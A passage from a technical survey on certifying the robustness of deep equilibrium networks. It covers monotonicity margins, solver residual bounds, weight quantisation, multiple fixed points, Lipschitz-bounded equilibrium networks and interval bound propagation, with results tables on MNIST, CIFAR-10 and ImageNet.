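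The faster method requires computing the matrix inverse in operation 2. For a dense n × n matrix, this takes on the order of n³ arithmetic operations, but the inverse can be reused for all iterations and all inputs until W changes. For convolutions, Winston and Kolter compute the inverse with the fast Fourier transform, which makes an iteration two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution.

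On Winston and Kolter's trained million-parameter CIFAR-10 model, forward-backward splitting failed for α above 0.125. Peaceman–Rachford converged much faster at its best α, but its speed did not rise or fall steadily with α. The norm of I − W grew during training, so the solver needed more iterations and they had to keep retuning α.

### Forcing a larger block to contract

The monotone condition applies to a block with one matrix and one activation. The multiscale DEQ, or MDEQ, is an image model that keeps states at several resolutions and combines them through convolutions, normalisation and ReLUs. It has no guarantee that a fixed point exists or that its solver converges. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka (2026) rebuild its block so that the distance between two states can grow by at most a factor q, which is a product of known factors. If q is below 1,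 Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point, and applying the block repeatedly converges to it. Iteration also converges for the second fixed-point problem, which training solves to obtain gradients, because its contraction factor is the norm of the block's derivative at the fixed point, which cannot exceed q.

The main obstacle was group normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a group of features and divides by their standard deviation. When the features are nearly equal, the division can stretch distances by a factor of 1/√ε (about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Sato and Iiduka keep the subtraction and drop the division. They also cap the norms of the convolutions, replace sums of old and new features with weighted averages, and set q by varying the slope of ReLU, which they keep at or below 1.

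| Model, about 10 million parameters | q | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Training speed | Iterations per test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDEQ | no useful bound | 93.23% | 1× | 18.0 (the cap) |
| Lipschitz MDEQ | 14.43 | 93.73% | 1.28× | 15.5 |
| Lipschitz MDEQ | 1.0 | 91.44% | 3.33× | 4.8 |
| Lipschitz MDEQ | 0.03 | 90.47% | 4.75× | 2.0 |

Only the last model has the guarantee, because a contraction needs q below 1. It trains 4.75 times as fast as MDEQ, but its accuracy is 2.76 percentage points lower. At q = 0.03, however, the state hardly influences its own next value. After two rounds, the remaining error is at most a thousandth of the first step, so this model is close to an ordinary network that applies its block twice.

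The bound also predicts actual convergence poorly. When Sato and Iiduka removed the cap on the convolutions from the model with q = 1.0, the solver needed fewer forward iterations in training (3.8 instead of 5.4) and accuracy rose to 91.94%. Restoring group normalisation made the solver reach its limit of 18 iterations again. Because q limits the block's response to its state, not to its input, it is not the L of the margin rule. A robustness certificate would also need a bound on the response to the input. Sato and Iiduka report no certified radii.

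### What a small residual proves

A solver stops after finitely many steps, at some state ẑ near the fixed point z*. The distance between them is unknown, but one more application of the block gives the residual

r = σ(Wẑ + c) − ẑ.

Let p = ẑ + r be the block's output. Since Wẑ = Wp − Wr, p satisfies

p = σ(Wp + c − Wr).

So p is the exact fixed point of the same network with its bias changed by −Wr.

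The margin limits how far such a change can move the fixed point. Suppose the bias changes by d and the fixed point by Δ. Each fixed point satisfies (I − W)z − c + g = 0 for some g in ∂f(z). Subtracting the two equations and multiplying by Δ gives

Δᵀ(I − W)Δ + Δᵀ(g′ − g) = Δᵀd.

The first term is at least m‖Δ‖², the second is not negative because ∂f is monotone, and the right side is at most ‖Δ‖‖d‖. Hence ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖d‖/m. With d = −Wr, the distance from p to z* is at most (‖W‖/m)‖r‖. Adding the distance from ẑ to p gives

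‖ẑ − z*‖ ≤ (1 + ‖W‖/m)·‖r‖.

Reading the scores from p instead of ẑ removes the 1 from the bound and needs no extra computation once the residual is known. If ‖W‖ = q < 1, then m ≥ 1 − q and the bound for ẑ is at most ‖r‖/(1 − q), the usual estimate for a contraction.

Li and colleagues use a related bound, ‖F(ẑ) + g‖/m for any g in ∂f(ẑ), where F(ẑ) = (I − W)ẑ − c. In the rotation example, this bound is ‖r‖, the first bound is 4‖r‖, and the true error is 0.32‖r‖. The first bound can be tighter with ReLU, for instance when a coordinate of ẑ is barely positive but the corresponding ReLU input is strongly negative.

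For weights that satisfy only the weighted condition, the solvers and the residual bound still work if Λ weights all lengths and inner products. Converting the bound back to ordinary length can loosen it by a factor of √(λmax/λmin), where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest entries of Λ. This factor is 3 for the earlier example with Λ = diag(1, 9).

Many solvers stop when the latest step is short, without measuring the residual. Winston and Kolter do this in training because the residual requires another evaluation of the block. The test depends on the step size α. In the rotation example, the error left after a damped step is 3 times the length of that step at α = 0.1, but 31 times at α = 0.01. Winston and Kolter found the effect minimal in practice, and a tolerance of 1% of the state's length did not reduce their models' accuracy. A certificate needs more care because a small residual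 can leave a much larger error. In Li and colleagues' network, ‖W‖/m is about 7.6, so a residual of 1% of the state's length proves only that the distance to the fixed point is at most 8.6% of that length.

### The cost to the certified radius

Suppose the solver always continues until the residual is at most τ. The computed list of scores then differs from the exact list by at most

e = ‖G‖(1 + ‖W‖/m)·τ

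in ℓ2. An error of this size can change the lead of the top score by √2·e. The exact lead at the clean input may be smaller than the computed lead by this amount, and at the perturbed input the computed lead may again be smaller than the exact one. The decision that the program actually returns is therefore safe within

(computed lead − 2√2·e) / (√2·L),

which is 2e/L less than the margin rule gives. With a single score the radius is (|score| − 2e)/L. A certificate for the ideal equilibrium network needs only the deduction at the clean input, but an attacker faces the program.

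The second deduction assumes that the solver meets the tolerance at every input in the ball, including untested ones. A program that answers after a fixed number of iterations, whatever the residual, breaks this assumption unless the guaranteed convergence rate shows that this number is sufficient. If the residual is still above the tolerance, the program should keep iterating or refuse to answer. If the tolerance is relative to the size of the state, the certifier also has to bound that size over the whole ball.

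In the two-coordinate network of Müller and colleagues, m = 0.5, ‖W‖ = 0.51 and the score is z₁ − z₂, so e is 2.86τ. At x = (0.2, 0.5), stopping after three rounds leaves a residual of 0.0101, which gives e = 0.029. Twice that exceeds the computed score of 0.0496, so no positive radius can be certified. With τ = 0.0001, the deduction 2e is 0.0006. Since L is 1 for ℓ∞ changes, the certified radius is then at least 0.0376, compared with 0.0385 for the exact fixed point.

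### Rounded steps and rounded weights

The analysis so far assumes exact arithmetic. Suppose each solver step multiplies the error by a factor q < 1 but adds a rounding error of at most δ. The added errors form a geometric series, so the state is eventually guaranteed to be within about δ/(1 − q) of the fixed point, and running the solver longer does not improve this bound. For Li and colleagues' network, the bound is about 130δ at the best forward-backward step size. Measuring the final residual usually gives a tighter bound, provided the certifier includes the rounding error from computing the residual.

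In *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, Borisevich (2026) works through the example z = tanh(−2z + x) for x between −1 and 1. Applying the right-hand side can double the distance between two states, but averaging its output with the current state halves the error at each step. Making b + 2 of these averaged updates and rounding each state to b + 4 binary places guarantees an error of at most 2⁻ᵇ. For example, 22 updates bring the total error, including error from computing tanh, below one millionth.

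Rounding the weights is more serious because it changes the equation. Hardware with little memory may quantise the weights, storing each in only a few bits. Let W + E be the rounded matrix. For every vector v, vᵀEv is at most ‖E‖‖v‖², so rounding lowers the margin by at most ‖E‖. Li and colleagues conclude that if ‖E‖ < m, the quantised network still has one fixed point and forward-backward splitting still reaches it with a suitable step size. Rounding U and b preserves both properties, because the margin does not depend on U or b.

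The fixed point still moves. The new one, z̃, satisfies z̃ = σ(Wz̃ + c + Ez̃), so the rounding has the same effect as adding Ez̃ to the bias. By the same argument as before, the fixed point moves by at most ‖E‖‖z̃‖/m. As a fraction of the original fixed point's norm, this shift is at most ‖E‖/(m − ‖E‖).

Li and colleagues tested the threshold by rounding the weights of their trained network. The solver stopped when the relative residual fell below 10⁻⁵ or after 2,000 steps.

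| Bits per weight | ‖E‖/m | Margin after rounding | Steps to converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | not reported | did not converge |
| 4 | 2.66 | −0.142 | did not converge |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.045 | about 1,730 |
| 8 | 0.15 | at least 0.192 | about 450 |
| unrounded | 0 | 0.227 | 424 |

Eight-bit weights left accuracy almost unchanged, at 98.24% compared with 98.22%. Four-bit weights worked only when the network was trained from scratch with rounded weights. It then reached 96.78% accuracy with a margin of 0.006. That margin is enough to prove convergence, but the residual bound divides by it, so the solver would have to reach a very small residual for a certificate to be useful.

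The five-bit network converged even though it fails the test ‖E‖ < m. The test assumes that all of the rounding error reduces the margin, which rarely happens. Once the rounded weights are known, it is better to compute their margin directly, as the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W − E. A worst-case estimate of ‖E‖ made before rounding is even cruder. For 100 coordinates and weights between −1 and 1, the estimate at eight bits is 0.39, while the actual value was 0.035.

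A positive margin is not necessary for a unique fixed point, although Li and colleagues also say it is. The earlier matrix with rows (0, 3) and (0, 0.5) is a counterexample. The solver's failure to converge at four bits does not show that the fixed point had disappeared.

The bound on how far rounding moves the fixed point held for all 2,560 test inputs, at 6, 8, 12 and 16 bits, and was 3 to 10 times larger than the actual movement. At 8 bits, it allows a movement of 18%, which could use up most of the robustness margin certified for the unrounded network. Certifying the quantised network from its own weights is better because the movement then doesn't matter.

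The certifier's arithmetic can also introduce errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with scores tx and −tx for a very small t. An earlier certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz bound to 0, so it would certify any input with a positive lead at every radius, even though the decision changes at x = 0. The verified certifier uses exact fractions and obtains a bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹². *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents the first Lipschitz-based check that accounts for rounding in both the network and the certifier. The check bounds the matrix norms in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error so that the result is never too small. For an equilibrium network, such a check would also have to cover the solver's steps and the final residual.

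### When there is more than one fixed point

Without a positive margin or another proof of uniqueness, a tiny residual shows only that the state nearly solves the equation, and the solution may not be the intended one. Borisevich illustrates this with z = tanh(2z + x), which has three fixed points when x is between about −0.533 and 0.533. At x = −0.51, two of them are 0.788 and −0.986, which give different classes if the sign of z decides the class.

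His method, continuation, specifies the answer by where it comes from. It starts from an input with a known fixed point and moves the input towards the target in small stages. After each stage it corrects the state with Newton's method, which replaces the equation by its tangent and solves that. The proof needs three bounds along the route:

- K bounds the norm of (I − J)⁻¹, where J is the derivative of the block with respect to the state.
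- B bounds how fast the moving input changes the block's output.
- H bounds how fast J changes with the state.

The fixed point then moves at a speed of at most KB. The procedure uses a radius ρ that satisfies KHρ ≤ 1/4 and stays within the region where the bounds hold. It takes at least 2KB/ρ stages, so the fixed point moves by at most ρ/2 per stage. Each correction reduces the error to at most a quarter of its size plus a rounding allowance. The state therefore never gets close enough to another fixed point to switch to it. More precision requires more corrections but no more stages. If the bounds cannot be verified within a set budget, the procedure returns an inconclusive result, which does not show whether a fixed point exists.

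In the tanh example, the intended route is more complicated because it passes through two folds, points where two fixed points merge and vanish as the input moves on. At a fold, (I − J)⁻¹ does not exist. Borisevich gets past a fold by following the curve of solutions and letting the input reverse direction. His program started at z = −0.8 and followed the curve through both folds to z = 0.788. A simpler program started at the same point, moved the input straight to −0.51 while correcting the state, and ended at z = −0.986 with a residual of essentially zero. Both runs used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so they illustrate the method but are not certified computations.

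Continuation offers little for a monDEQ, because there is only one fixed point and the splitting methods already reach it at a known rate. Borisevich's general construction can start from such a solver, but its bound on the number of solver steps grows with the cube of 1/(1 − q), whereas the number needed when running the solver directly grows only linearly in 1/(1 − q).

Choosing a fixed point also does not make the decision robust. In the example, the upper fold is at x ≈ −0.533, so lowering the input from −0.51 by about 0.023 makes the chosen fixed point disappear. The only remaining fixed point is close to −1, in the other class.

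## Lipschitz bounds for equilibrium networks

The margin rule requires a unique output that a solver can reach and the Lipschitz constant L from the input to the scores. Multiplying layer norms does not give a useful bound on L, because the network is equivalent to infinitely many layers. Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021) proved in *Estimating Lipschitz Constants of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* that the monotonicity margin m itself gives a bound on L.

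### Sensitivity from the margin

Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let their fixed points differ by Δz. The values that enter the activation then differ by WΔz + UΔx. The slope condition on σ, used as in the uniqueness proof, gives

Δzᵀ(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0, or equivalently Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ΔzᵀUΔx.

The left side of the second inequality is at least m‖Δz‖², and the right side is at most ‖Δz‖‖U‖‖Δx‖. Hence

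‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖/m) · ‖Δx‖,

and the scores satisfy L ≤ ‖G‖‖U‖/m. This is the earlier bound on the effect of a changed bias, with UΔx as the change. Pabbaraju and colleagues took a longer route and followed the difference through the steps of a splitting method.

The bound does not grow with depth because the proof compares the two fixed points directly. One could instead track the sensitivity sₖ of the state after k rounds. Each round multiplies the old difference by at most ‖W‖ and adds a new contribution from the input, so sₖ₊₁ ≤ ‖W‖sₖ + ‖U‖. The resulting bound never exceeds ‖U‖/(1 − ‖W‖) if ‖W‖ < 1, but grows without limit if ‖W‖ > 1. For the earlier matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0), it reaches about 350,000‖U‖ after ten rounds. Since m = 1 for this matrix, the fixed point actually moves by at most ‖U‖ per unit of input.

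A network with a small margin can still be very sensitive to its input. For positive x, the equation z = ReLU((1 − m)z + x) has the solution z = x/m, which attains the bound. At m = 0.01, a small change in x changes z by 100 times as much, and fixed-point iteration takes hundreds of steps to converge.

A certificate needs an upper bound on each norm and a lower bound on m. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate an operator norm, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early makes the certified radius too large, and point to Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

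Pabbaraju and colleagues also bound how much a change in the weights can change the output. They use this bound to derive generalization bounds, which limit the gap between a network's error on training data and its error on new data. These generalization bounds do not worsen with depth either.

### The certificate for the two-coordinate network

For the network of Müller and colleagues, m = 0.5 and ‖U‖ = 0.141. The output is y = z₁ − z₂, so ‖G‖ = √2 and the bound is L ≤ 0.4.

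Near the input x = (0.2, 0.5) both ReLUs stay active, and solving the two linear equations gives

y = (5x₁ − x₂)/13.

The slope of this function is √26/13 ≈ 0.392, so the bound of 0.4 is 2% too high. The score is 1/26, which gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.0385/0.4 ≈ 0.096. The decision boundary lies at a distance of about 0.098.

The loss is this small because W and U only rotate and scale, so they act the same in every direction. The remaining 2% comes from the rotation in I − W. This matrix multiplies every length by √0.26 ≈ 0.51, while the margin is only 0.5.

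The ℓ2 certificate also gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.068, since a square with sides of 2 × 0.068 fits inside a disc of radius 0.096. This is larger than the 0.038 obtained earlier from NEMON's bound. The conversion shrinks the radius by only a factor of √2 because the input has just two entries.

### Fixing the bound before training

Like the product of layer norms, ‖G‖‖U‖/m multiplies worst cases that may not occur together. It also requires an ordinary margin, which some well-posed networks lack. Revay and colleagues instead choose a bound γ in advance and restrict the weights so that L ≤ γ holds. Their derivation comes from control theory and treats the squared size of a change as its energy. The bound ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖ is the same as

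γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δy‖² ≥ 0,

which means that the suitably scaled input energy minus the output energy is never negative. It is enough to show that this difference is at least as large as some quantity already known to be non-negative. The slope condition provides one. For any diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries,

2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz + UΔx − Δz) ≥ 0.

So the network has the bound γ if, for all Δx and Δz,

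γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖GΔz‖² ≥ 2ΔzᵀΛ(WΔz + UΔx − Δz).

For a given Δz, the input change that comes closest to violating this is Δx = UᵀΛΔz/γ. Substituting it leaves a condition on the weights alone:

2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (1/γ)GᵀG − (1/γ)ΛUUᵀΛ must be positive definite.

A network that satisfies this inequality is a Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium network, or LBEN. The first three terms are the weighted condition for well-posedness, and the last two only subtract from them, so every LBEN has exactly one fixed point for each input. Conversely, any network that meets the weighted condition satisfies the inequality for some γ, though possibly a very large one.

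The LBEN inequality can give much smaller bounds than simpler methods. With the earlier matrix W, whose rows are (0, 3) and (0, 0.5), and with U and G equal to the identity, the network has no positive margin, so the basic bound does not apply. Repeating the basic proof with weights gives L ≤ ‖ΛU‖/m′, where m′ is the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of Λ(I − W). The best choice, Λ = diag(1, 10), yields L ≤ 20. The LBEN inequality, with Λ close to diag(0.156, 3.20), holds for every γ above 6.40. When both ReLUs are active, the network multiplies the input by (I − W)⁻¹, whose norm is also 6.40, so no smaller bound is possible. For Müller and colleagues' network, the inequality also lowers the bound from 0.4 to the true slope of 0.392, with Λ close to diag(7.85, 11.77).

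The bound is usually not exact for larger networks, because the proof lets every coordinate have any slope between 0 and 1, including combinations that the network may never produce. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, certify monDEQs on MNIST more successfully than the basic bound allows, but must solve larger optimisation problems.

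A Lipschitz bound computed with some non-diagonal matrices Λ may be too small, which would make the certificate false. An earlier test for ordinary networks allowed these matrices on the grounds that all units share the same activation. But Revay and colleagues explain that two units with the same activation can be at different points on its curve, so equal changes in their inputs can produce different changes in their outputs.

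To satisfy the inequality throughout training, Revay and colleagues add two terms to their formula for W:

W = I − Ψ(GᵀG/(2γ) + Ψ⁻¹UUᵀΨ⁻¹/(2γ) + VᵀV + εI + S).

The other symbols are as before. With Λ = Ψ⁻¹, the terms in G and U cancel those in the inequality and leave 2VᵀV + 2εI, which is positive definite. An ordinary optimiser can therefore change U, G, V, S and Ψ freely, since W changes to compensate if U or G grows. On MNIST, training with γ = 5 took 14.8 seconds per pass, about as long as training a monDEQ.

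Convolutional networks are harder because the term GᵀG is not a convolution, so the fast Fourier transform no longer gives the inverse that Peaceman–Rachford splitting needs. Revay and colleagues switch to FISTA, an accelerated method that needs no inverse. But FISTA's convergence theorem covers minimisation problems, so, like their first existence argument, it applies only if ΛW is symmetric. Forward-backward splitting also avoids the inverse, and its convergence guarantee covers these weights even when ΛW is not symmetric.

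### What the bound does in trained networks

Revay and colleagues trained networks with 80 ReLU units on MNIST and searched for pairs of inputs that maximize the ratio of output distance to input distance. The largest ratio found is a lower bound on L. They also attacked the test images with a single gradient step of ℓ2 size at most 5 or 10.

| Network | Proved bound on L | Largest stretch found | Error, no attack | Error, size 5 | Error, size 10 |
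|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | – | 239 | 2.08% | 48.8% | 77.9% |
| monDEQ | – | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% | 88.6% |
| LBEN, γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% | 95.4% |
| LBEN, γ = 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% | 85.5% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.372 | 4.44% | 16.1% | 65.0% |
| LBEN, γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% | 42.6% |

For γ of 1 or less, the observed stretch is 86% to 93% of the proved bound, so the bound is nearly tight. Accuracy falls only slightly at first. Going from a monDEQ to γ = 1 raises the error without attack by 0.3 percentage points and cuts the error under attacks of size 5 by almost two thirds. An ordinary network trained to have large margins relative to its Lipschitz constant had higher error both with and without attacks. Its most strongly regularized version had an error of 12.2% without attack and 78.4% at size 5.

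The attack results are weaker evidence than the bounds. The unconstrained network has by far the largest stretch, yet its error under attacks of size 5 is lower than the monDEQ's. The attack takes only one gradient step, which works poorly on an irregular function, so a stronger attack might reverse the order. Revay and colleagues don't report certified accuracy, which would settle the comparison at each radius.

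The value of γ also doesn't determine by itself how robust an LBEN is. Dividing all the scores by five turns an LBEN with γ = 5 into one with γ = 1 that makes the same decisions and has the same certified radii. The two settings therefore allow the same classifiers, and the differences in the table come from training. The usual training objective favors a large gap between the correct class's score and the others, and when γ is small, a network can achieve this only by keeping its decision boundaries far from the training images.

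A second experiment used photographs of house numbers (the SVHN collection) and networks with one convolutional layer of 40 channels. The network with γ = 2 had an error of 22.75%, compared with 19.5% for a monDEQ, but under attacks of size 10 its error was 56%, compared with the monDEQ's 72%. The largest stretch found was 0.8, which is 40% of the proved bound. Revay and colleagues suspect the bound is this loose because they let groups of coordinates share one entry of Λ to save computation.

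### Ordinary layers as equilibrium networks

Researchers have put far more work into Lipschitz bounds for ordinary networks, and much of it transfers. In 2023, Havens, Araujo and colleagues, in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that several of the leading designs are special cases of an LBEN with the same proved bound. One is the SLL layer, which computes

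x⁺ = x − 2KT⁻¹σ(Kᵀx + b),

where K holds the weights and T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − KᵀK has no negative eigenvalues. Suppose that two inputs to this layer differ by Δ, and let s be the resulting difference after the activation. Then

‖Δ⁺‖² ≤ ‖Δ‖² − 4(KᵀΔ − s)ᵀT⁻¹s ≤ ‖Δ‖².

The last step applies the slope condition again, with the entries of T⁻¹ as weights. The layer never increases the distance between two inputs, so a stack of such layers has L ≤ 1.

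The whole stack can be written as an equilibrium network whose state z collects the activations of all layers. Each layer depends only on the input and earlier layers, so W has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, and a single pass through the layers computes the fixed point. When Λ contains the entries of each layer's 2T⁻¹, the LBEN inequality sums the layers' energy balances, and the terms that link different layers cancel.

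The same construction covers AOL layers, in which a diagonal rescaling keeps the norm of the weight matrix at or below 1, and Sandwich layers, which place the activation between two matrices, A and B, that satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A monDEQ with G = I and ‖U‖ ≤ m also becomes an LBEN with γ = 1.

These translations often make the matrix in the LBEN inequality positive semidefinite but not positive definite. Havens and colleagues prove that semidefiniteness is enough for the Lipschitz bound if the network is known to be well-posed for another reason, such as a triangular W. Without this result, one could still rewrite a monDEQ as an LBEN, but only with a larger γ and hence smaller certified radii.

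An LBEN can therefore represent every function that these layers can with the same bound, and others too, because it also allows feedback. But Havens and colleagues found that an LBEN trained from random weights certified only 36.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 55.5% for a small SLL network. When they converted the trained SLL network into an LBEN and trained it further, the figure rose to 56.2%. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure raised it from 28.8% to 29.1%. These were the best ℓ2 results for equilibrium networks at the time, but the gains over SLL are small. They may also come from the extra training rather than from feedback, because Havens and colleagues did not train an SLL network for the same 40 extra passes through the data.

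The gain was larger on MNIST, where the starting model was a monDEQ with ‖U‖ ≤ m. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 63.4% to 73.1%, and ordinary accuracy from 88.6% to 92.7%. Both ordinary accuracies are well below the 98% that monDEQs reach without a limit on L.

Any such limit is still better than none. Havens and colleagues read from a graph by Pabbaraju and colleagues that an equilibrium network on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of only about 10% at a radius of 0.01, which is about one-fourteenth of 36/255.

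### The gap to the best ordinary networks

The best Lipschitz-bounded networks without feedback perform far better than equilibrium networks. In the table below, the first three rows come from Havens and colleagues, and the results for larger networks come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). All radii are for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. They are small. A change of size 36/255, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 entries, shifts each entry by about two thirds of a brightness level, on a scale of 256 levels.

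| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBEN, random start | – | 45.1% | 36.1% | 27.7% | 20.7% |
| Small SLL | – | 65.4% | 55.5% | 45.8% | 36.3% |
| LBEN, from small SLL | – | 65.5% | 56.2% | 47.2% | 38.0% |
| AOL, large | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, extra large | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
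| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The gap is partly due to network size. Havens and colleagues kept their SLL network small, with eight channels in each convolutional layer, because an equilibrium network has to solve for a fixed point for every input. In 2026, Sato and Iiduka still described solver time as the main drawback of equilibrium models.

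The other obstacle, specific to images, is the size of the convolutions after conversion to an LBEN. An ordinary convolution combines each pixel with its immediate neighbours, typically using nine weights per pair of channels. The conversion requires a matrix square root, which for such a convolution generally spreads over the entire image, so a 32 by 32 image needs 1,024 weights per pair of channels. Havens and colleagues penalize the weights far from the centre to keep them small, but this does not reduce the storage or computation required. Those requirements prevented them from moving on to Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are somewhat larger.

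LipNeXt avoids both problems. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve all lengths, and the product of the layers' norms is 1, which is a fairly tight bound. Earlier designs computed an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step, often through matrix inverses or Fourier transforms. Hu and colleagues instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation after every step. They approximate this rotation with a few matrix products and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. To combine neighbouring pixels, they shift some channels by one pixel. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all lengths only if it is a shift, with or without a sign change.

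Their activation replaces some entries with their absolute values, which preserves the size of negative entries that ReLU would set to zero. It would not meet the monotone condition for equilibrium networks, because its slope is −1 for negative inputs. Still, activations with slopes between 0 and 1 do not necessarily limit what a network can approximate. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks built from 1-Lipschitz SLL layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

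Certification needs large leads as well as a low L. At L = 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 takes a lead of 0.2, and a radius of 1 takes a lead of 1.41. A common way to train for large leads, described by Brau and colleagues, is to subtract the required lead from the correct label's score before computing the training loss, which pushes the network to score the correct label higher than the others by that amount. Training for a larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255. The same architecture reached 41.0% and 22.4% when trained for a radius of 1.

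Now that orthogonality takes less computation, the amount of training data limits certified accuracy more than model size does. On CIFAR-10, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one but has a lower certified accuracy at 108/255, a sign that it overfits the training images. Adding images from a generative model raised its certified accuracy from 43.3% to 54.9% without any change in size. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter model's 41.2% is only slightly better than the 40.7% of BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters that did use generated images. Brau and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so equal gains require exponentially more data.

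In Hu and colleagues' tests on 400 ImageNet classes, extra depth, the main attraction of an equilibrium network, helped less than extra width. At a fixed width, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave 26.8%. At a fixed depth of 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised that accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off.

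## Bounding the outputs for a whole region of inputs

A Lipschitz constant applies to all inputs, so it must be large enough for the region where the network's output changes fastest. Near a particular input, the output may change much more slowly because many ReLUs may stay at zero. For example, the solution of z = ReLU(0.9z + x) is 10x for positive x, so L is 10. But the solution is 0 for every x between −1.5 and −0.5. If x moves by up to 0.5 from −1, the constant only guarantees that the output changes by at most 5, although it doesn't change at all.

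Computing bounds for one region at a time can recover this difference, but it requires a new calculation for every input. The gain is largest for ℓ∞ changes, where the ℓ2 bounds for monDEQs work poorly. Chen and colleagues tested a monDEQ with 87 state coordinates on 100 MNIST images. The basic bound from the monotonicity margin certified 91 of them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1. It certified none at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01, although a standard attack at that radius failed on 99. Converting the bound from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides the certified radius by 28 for images of this size.

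### Why an unbounded loop is a problem

Verifiers for ordinary networks follow a set of values through the layers instead of a single input. They start with the ball around x, compute a set that contains every possible output of the first layer, pass this set to the second layer, and so on. If the same class has the highest score in every list of scores in the final set, the verifier certifies the decision. The sets never leave out a value that the network can produce, but they may be too large, so the verifier can fail to certify a decision that is in fact robust.

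The program that evaluates an equilibrium network repeats a step until the state passes a convergence test, rather than stopping at a last layer. Two inputs in the same ball may need different numbers of repetitions. The verifier has only a set of possible states, which is usually not enough to determine whether the test has been passed.

The standard remedy in program analysis is Kleene iteration. After each round, the verifier joins the new set with the old one, replacing them with a set that contains both, and it stops when the set no longer grows. The result covers every state the loop can reach, however many rounds the loop runs. Verifying an equilibrium network requires less coverage, because the network's output depends only on the fixed points. The joined set also contains the intermediate states and points between them, since the join of two simple shapes must itself be a simple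 shape.

Müller and colleagues show the loss of precision on their two-coordinate network, with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 around x = (0.2, 0.5). By the earlier formula y = (5x₁ − x₂)/13, the score y in this ball ranges from 0.015 to 0.062, so the decision is always class 1. Kleene iteration gave a range for y that included 0, even when they left the first two rounds out of the join. Kleene iteration also gave a range from 0 to infinity for a loop that computes the square roots of numbers between 16 and 25.

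### Lower and upper limits from one equation

The simplest set is a box, which gives each coordinate a lower and an upper limit. Let the input lie between x_lo and x_hi, and let l and h be the limits on the state. Split W into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones, and do the same for U and G. The smallest value that Wz can take in the box is then at least W⁺l + W⁻h. If the activation never decreases, limits that reproduce themselves satisfy

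l = σ(W⁺l + W⁻h + U⁺x_lo + U⁻x_hi + b)

h = σ(W⁺h + W⁻l + U⁺x_hi + U⁻x_lo + b).

Lower and upper bounds l and h on the equilibrium state can be computed together by solving an equilibrium network with twice as many state coordinates. Wei and Kolter (2022) proposed this in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, as an alternative to propagating intervals through endless iterations. They proved that the larger network has exactly one solution under a suitable parameterization of the weights. The scores then lie between G⁺l + G⁻h and G⁺h + G⁻l, where G⁺ and G⁻ contain the positive and negative entries of the output matrix G.

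The enlarged equation needs a stricter condition than the original one. Written in terms of l + h and h − l, its weight matrix splits into two blocks, W for the sum and |W| for the difference. Its operator norm is therefore the larger of ‖W‖ and ‖|W|‖, as *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) also proves, and ‖|W|‖ is always at least as large as ‖W‖. The earlier 45-degree rotation scaled by 0.9 passes the norm test, but its enlarged equation fails because bounding each coordinate separately loses the cancellation between the rotation's entries.

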